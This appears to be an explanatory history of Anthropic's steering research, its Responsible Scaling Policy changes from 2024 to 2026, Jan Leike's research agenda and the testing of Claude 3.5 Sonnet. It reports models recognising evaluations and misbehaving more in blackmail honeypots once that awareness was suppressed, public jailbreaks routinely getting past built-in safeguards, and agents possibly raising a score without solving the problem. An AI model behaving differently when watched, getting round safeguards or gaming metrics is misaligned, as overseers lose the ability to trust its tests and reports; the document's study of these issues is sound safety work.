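An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero if the instruction asked for a recipe. The researchers chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions, then measured performance on the other half.

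Prompting did best, with an average of 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. Anthropic's features had beaten essentially the same activation-difference method in five cases out of seven, but this time that method used 144 training examples per concept instead of one or two. Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a comparison of prompting with an automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire, also reports serious difficulty keeping steered text coherent.

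The SAEs scored poorly partly because AxBench used automatically generated labels, which often described individual words and missed broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix this by matching features in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They kept at most 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each. Features from several forums then performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

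Some SAE features are thus much better for steering than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a well-matched feature, and a developer may not find one that matches a particular concept. They described steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products. They thought it was mainly valuable in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

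### Steering in checks before release

Anthropic has since used steering to investigate new models before releasing them. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers examined this concern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model had become increasingly aware of evaluations late in training, and SAE features related to evaluations had become active more often.

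The researchers then used steering to suppress these features. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects in longer simulated conversations and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave. One scenario used emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the steered model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

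Suppressing a model's awareness of evaluations is a better use of steering than changing what an assistant talks about, because prompting is a poor substitute. Telling a model that it is not in a test may make it more suspicious. The off-target effects from the 2024 study are still a problem, since suppressing a feature could increase misbehaviour just by disturbing the model. Researchers can check for this by steering unrelated features by the same amount. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also tested the effect of this suppression in Claude Mythos in 2026.

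In June 2026, Anthropic also planned to use steering in a product. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes its plan to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models. The methods included altered prompts and steering vectors, which are directions added to the model's activations. Anthropic did not intend to tell users when this happened. After a strongly negative reaction, it dropped the plan within 48 hours and said a weaker model would answer such requests, with a visible notice to the user.

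## The scaling policy, Jan Leike's arrival and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Interpretability was still a research project in 2024, and Anthropic decided whether a model was safe to release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 20 May 2024, eight months after adopting the policy, the company described how it was working in practice. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets out five commitments:

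1. Identify and publish "Red Line Capabilities", meaning abilities that would make a model too risky to store or release under ASL-2.
2. Test models for these abilities, and treat a model as having them unless the tests show otherwise.
3. Develop the stronger ASL-3 standard, and pause training or deployment if necessary until it is in place.
4. Before doing anything that requires ASL-3, publish the further abilities that would require ASL-4.
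5. Check that the company is following the policy, with outside validation of its safeguards and oversight by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

Anthropic tested a new model before release if it had reached four times the compute of the last model tested. It also tested models that reached that threshold during training, and re-tested its most capable model every three months, because fine-tuning can add abilities between large training runs. The tests covered hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

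### What Anthropic admitted

Anthropic conceded that parts of the original policy were ambiguous. It had also tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, so that production pressures would not lead it to relax its standards. It accepted that this could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds".

A harder problem was that no test is guaranteed to reveal everything a model can do. Better prompts or extra training may bring out an ability the testers missed, and someone who stole the model could try both. Anthropic saw no clear line between trying very hard to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

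Anthropic's testers estimated that Claude 3 Opus had about a 30% chance of passing the warning level for autonomy after three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, with no further large-scale training. They gave the same estimate for passing at least one of the CBRN warning levels. When a reader in an online discussion asked how high such an estimate would have to be before Anthropic treated the level as passed, an employee replied that the warning levels already included a safety margin. Passing one would oblige the company to pause until it had put stronger safeguards in place or designed new tests showing that the model was still below the red line. The option of designing new tests made the pause less strict, since a company that wants to continue has an incentive to find a test that lets it.

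About 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related areas. The company thought a model would most likely be stolen through a compromised employee device, so it was introducing temporary access that more than one person had to approve. Staff could anonymously report concerns about the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out.

Readers on the forum LessWrong welcomed the reporting channel but asked why Anthropic had not published its details, since a company with a weak system could describe it in the same words. Others asked where staff could report concerns outside the company. An Anthropic employee replied that a published document would reveal little about whether the company upheld the policy, and that government reporting channels were a matter for governments. By July 2026, staff reporting through the channel could choose between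 several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and any report about the officer's own conduct went to at least one board member.

### The pause commitment from 2024 to 2026

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

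Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October, describes what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The company would first try temporary measures with the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

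A footnote in the same version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

The October version also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had run some without basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that these lapses added minimal risk. The new version also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for a general argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds. This was reasonable because the best tests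 change every few months, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept to its policy.

The fourth commitment, to describe the next level in advance, became controversial in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because it had not publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic's side replied that the policy specified which abilities would require ASL-4, and that the company had tested Opus 4 for them. The reply is fair under the May 2024 wording, which asked for a list of abilities. But two months before the release, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching it, and in February 2026 it described the safeguards for its higher levels as "largely undefined".

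That month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
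- A single company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".
- If one company paused and less careful ones did not, the least careful would set the pace.

Williams and Freund thought the old commitment had been useful because breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also noted that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a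 promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, still contains two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

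In exchange, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If those reasons depend heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outsiders learn more than they did in 2024, but it is harder for them to judge whether Anthropic has broken its commitments. Releasing a model with a red-line ability and no ASL-3 safeguards would have plainly breached the May 2024 commitments, whereas the current policy allows Anthropic to acknowledge a high level of risk, explain its reasons and proceed.

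### Jan Leike's move from OpenAI

Eight days after the reflections post, Jan Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's task was to work out how to control future AI systems much more capable than today's. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after setting it up. When he left, Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) adds that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.

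Leike said he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic and named three research areas:

- **Scalable oversight** is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily judge for themselves.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** asks whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model without holding it down to the supervisor's level.
- **Automated alignment research** means using AI systems to do the safety research.

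On his homepage, Leike says he co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. That project involves all three areas, because people would have to trust research they could not fully check.

In April 2026 Leike and four colleagues published a result that combined two of them. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that they gave a weak-to-strong problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

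share recovered = (P − P_weak) / (P_true − P_weak)

P is the strong model's score after training with the new method, P_weak is its score with ordinary weak supervision, and P_true is its score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between P_weak and P_true in seven days, while the agents recovered 97% in five days at a total cost of $18,000. If P_weak were 60 and P_true were 80, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

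This result is impressive, but the problem was unusually convenient because it had a numerical score that the agents could try to raise. Much alignment research has no such score, and agents that optimise one may raise it without helping with the underlying problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner addressed part of this concern in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and measured progress on public benchmarks. The best methods substantially reduced the failures while largely preserving general ability. For deception, the best method also held up in a separate multi-turn audit and on a model 4.5 times larger.

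The team has also built tools for testing models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behavioural evaluations, and Petri, which audits a model's behaviour automatically. The January 2026 version of Petri added 70 scenarios and better ways to stop models from recognising tests.

### The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 20 June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Claude 3 Opus at twice the speed. It cost $3 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price of Opus, and $15 per million output tokens. The context window stayed at 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* compares it with earlier models and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

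| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, no examples) | 88.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% |
| Python coding (HumanEval) | 92.0% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| Questions about images (MMMU) | 68.3% | 59.4% | 69.1% |
| Anthropic's own test of agentic coding | 64% | 38% | not tested |

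Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models in the world, but it did not lead on every benchmark. Anthropic claimed a new record on MMLU, which held for the 90.4% the model scored with five worked examples in the prompt. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4o scored slightly higher. Anthropic released the current model in the Sonnet line, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September 2026.

The most significant result for safety was in agentic coding. The model had to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, which typically meant changing three or four files. It could run its code and correct its own mistakes, and it succeeded only if its code passed tests it could not see.

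### Why it stayed at ASL-2

According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not cross the fourfold threshold, so the policy did not require the full set of tests. The company tested it anyway, partly to improve its methods. For CBRN weapons, it ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts. For hacking, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. For autonomy, it had to write working code, much as in the agentic coding test.

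Anthropic had set a threshold of concern for each area, deliberately below the point at which ASL-3 would apply. If the model had crossed one, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the testers and outside experts would have met. The model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus in the risky areas but crossed none of the thresholds, so it stayed at ASL-2. The addendum contains no scores for these tests, so readers cannot tell how close it came.

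Refusals can also hide what a model can do. Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers the model would normally refuse to give, but acknowledged that its results might still understate the model's abilities, because a model trained to be harmless may hedge.

The British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with its American counterpart (US AISI) under an agreement between the two governments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made an initial exploration of the model's autonomy.

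### Objections to the tests and the release

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access. Anthropic had described its methods for getting round refusals as internal, and would presumably have mentioned deeper access if it had granted any. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. A tester with ordinary access and little time could miss abilities that users would later find. Inferring shallow access from Anthropic's silence is reasonable, though Anthropic could easily have said what access it gave.

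Commenters on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also questioned the fourfold threshold. The success rate in agentic coding had risen from 38% to 64% without triggering it, and one commenter thought a jump of this size should be enough to require testing. Another described a possible loophole. Suppose a company trains a model with one unit of compute, then trains a smaller model for much longer, using three units, and gets about the same ability at a lower running cost. It then trains a large model with nine units. Each model uses only three times the compute of the one before, but the last uses nine times as much as the first.

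The reply was that the rule concerns effective compute, which also counts improvements in method. If the first two models perform equally well, they have the same effective compute, and the last model is far over the threshold. Anthropic had not explained in detail how it calculated the figure, but its October 2024 policy supports this reading because it defines effective compute by performance. This closes the loophole but does not fully answer the objection about coding, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during the main phase of training, and later fine-tuning can greatly improve coding. The policy covered such gains only by requiring new tests after a fixed time, which Anthropic then doubled.

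The other dispute was about competition. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and now their company was ahead of OpenAI on several benchmarks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. The writer Gwern Branwen had the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. But one Anthropic employee recalled never having that impression, even before joining. When a commenter asked the company, it replied that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

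Nobody has produced a written promise, so Anthropic probably did not break one. But the recollections are similar enough to suggest that some supporters had good reason to expect restraint, and the company was slow to correct them. Its defenders argued that the scaling policy was better than such a promise because it tied releases to the harm a model could do, regardless of what competitors had released. Under the 2023 version, dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. This answer was coherent in June 2024, but the October footnote weakened it, and the 2026 policy abandoned the principle as a general rule.

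### The October upgrade and the missing Opus

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and, unlike in June, published detailed results. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with the June version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not dramatically better at hacking. In the American test it solved 13 of 40 public challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model. In the British test it solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. In biology it mostly scored well below human experts, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialist software. This supports Anthropic's concern that a test can miss what a model could do with better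 tools.

The clearest finding was that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British team could also routinely get round them. The ASL-2 classification therefore rested mainly on the model's limited abilities, since its refusals would not have stopped a determined user. In their technical report, the US AISI and UK AISI warn against treating the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The institutes had limited time with the model and tested only a few areas.

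Anthropic had also promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model, by the end of 2024, but it never did. The update notes in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* list Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an upgraded version of that model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The next Opus model Anthropic released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.
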